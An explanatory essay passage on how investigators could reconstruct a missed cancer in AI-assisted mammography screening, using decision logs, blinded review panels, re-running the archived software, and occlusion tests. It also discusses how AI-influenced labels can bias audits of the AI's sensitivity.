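Suppose the clinic in the invented case kept a full log. It shows that the reader recorded "normal" before the software displayed its score of 0.8, that the threshold was 0.6, and that the approved version of the software was running. She then spent another 40 seconds on the images, compared them with the previous mammogram and reported the scan as normal because she could see no change.

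The log shows that the AI could not have influenced her first opinion on this scan, and that she did not miss the flag or dismiss it in a second or two. If the log had shown that she looked for only two seconds, investigators would have had a serious question for her and for whoever set her workload.

They next need to know whether the cancer was visible. A panel that knew the diagnosis would see a tumour on the old mammogram more easily, so the investigators should mix the patient's scan with others and ask several radiologists to read them without the AI output or the outcomes. If most of them recall the patient, the original reader probably made an ordinary mistake, but if none do, she read the image as well as her colleagues.

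Engineers can then run the archived software on the stored image. It should return 0.8 again, and a different score would suggest that the file had changed or the log was wrong. They can also crop or brighten the image slightly and rerun the software. If the score swings between 0.5 and 0.9, small changes to the image could have changed the original flag.

Another test is to cover the place where doctors later found the tumour. If the score falls to 0.3, and covering other areas of the same size barely changes it, the software was probably responding to something at that spot, though the test would not show what. The test can also mislead, because an image with a covered patch may be unlike anything in the training data. The same problem affected Poolpol and colleagues' tests of heatmaps.

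Records of similar cases show how the clinic's rule has worked for other women. Suppose readers had dismissed 400 flags with scores near 0.8, and 16 of those women (4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 6.4%) developed cancer within three years. The investigators could ask why the clinic let one reader dismiss such flags instead of sending them to a second reader. The first reader could not have known the rate unless the clinic had told her.

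The investigators have to judge, however, which cases count as similar. Closer matches make the comparison more relevant, but there are fewer of them, so the estimate is less precise. If the investigators counted only women with the same breast density and the same X-ray machine, they might have 40 cases with 2 cancers. The rate would be 5%, but with an interval of roughly 1% to 17%, so they could conclude little about this woman.

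The investigators would still not know what the software had responded to, whether the reader would have recalled the woman if the software had given a reason, or how an earlier diagnosis would have affected her health. If the panel saw nothing, nobody could be sure that the tumour was detectable at the time.

People could still answer for their own parts in the decision. The reader could account for both times she looked at the image. The named manager could account for the threshold and the rule that let one reader dismiss a flag. The developer could account for the accuracy it had promised and any faults it knew about.

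A stored first reading would matter even more if the AI had missed the cancer. The log might show that the reader first wanted to recall the woman, but changed the decision to "normal" after seeing the AI's score of 0.1. Without the first reading, the file would show only that the reader and the AI agreed, and investigators could easily conclude that the cancer had been too hard to see.

### Records can make agreement safer

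A permanent log also preserves evidence that a patient's lawyer could use against the reader. This may encourage the reader to agree with the AI, although a promise to delete the AI's result made little difference in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment.

The design of the log can add to the pressure to agree with the AI. If the software requires a written reason when a reader overrules the AI but lets her agree with one click, agreeing saves time as well as trouble. The Allegheny hotline created a similar imbalance by requiring approval to dismiss very high scores. A clinic could ask for a short reason whenever the AI flags a scan, whether the reader agrees or disagrees.

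Reviews create the same problem if they begin only when a dismissed flag turns out to be cancer. Readers then have to explain their errors only when they disagreed with the score. A fairer review would also sample accepted flags that led to needless recalls, accepted all-clears that missed a cancer, and false flags that readers correctly dismissed. This takes the hospital more time, but it gives readers a reason to judge each scan well instead of simply matching the score.

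### Audits can flatter the AI

A hospital that audits its AI needs to know which patients had the disease. The readers' final reports are the easiest source, but readers write these after seeing the AI output. If that output led a reader to overlook a cancer, the audit would count the scan as healthy and the AI's negative result as correct.

Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 80 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Readers report cancer in 72 of those 80. At the detection rates in Taib and colleagues' experiment (71% without the AI and 39% with it), readers would report about 14 of the other 20 cancers if they had not seen the AI output, and about 8 if they had. An audit that counted only the cancers readers reported would estimate the AI's sensitivity at 84% (72 of 86) in the first case and 90% (72 of 80) in the second. The second estimate is higher because the AI output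 led readers to miss more of the cancers it had not flagged.

Baltay and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the AI had learned from the same collection of labels that the researchers then used to evaluate it. Their study differs from the problem here because nobody who labelled the X-rays had seen the AI's output. Students judged the X-rays once with the AI and once without it, at least 28 days apart, in random order. The AI raised their accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain.

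A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays without seeing the collection's labels or the AI's predictions. They found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students were right 78.4% of the time without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the 23 ambiguous X-rays, where the AI had moved students towards the collection's labels. The gain was also not significant when the researchers kept all 50 X-rays and counted the ambiguous ones as either all healthy or all diseased.

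The new grades may not be closer to the truth. The three graders often disagreed before discussing the images, with a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale. The experiment shows that an AI's measured benefit can depend on who supplied the labels. It can't show how large this effect would be in a hospital, because the participants were teenagers without medical training and the AI was deliberately mediocre.

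Biopsies and later diagnoses give screening programmes a better standard, but cancers that both the AI and the reader missed can take years to appear in the figures.

In the meantime, a hospital can ask readers who haven't seen the AI output to check a sample of scans. For measuring sensitivity, many scans on which the AI and the first reader disagreed, plus some on which they agreed, would be far better than a random sample, because 1,000 randomly chosen mammograms would include only about 6 cancers. The hospital would then need to adjust the results for how often the two disagree in practice.
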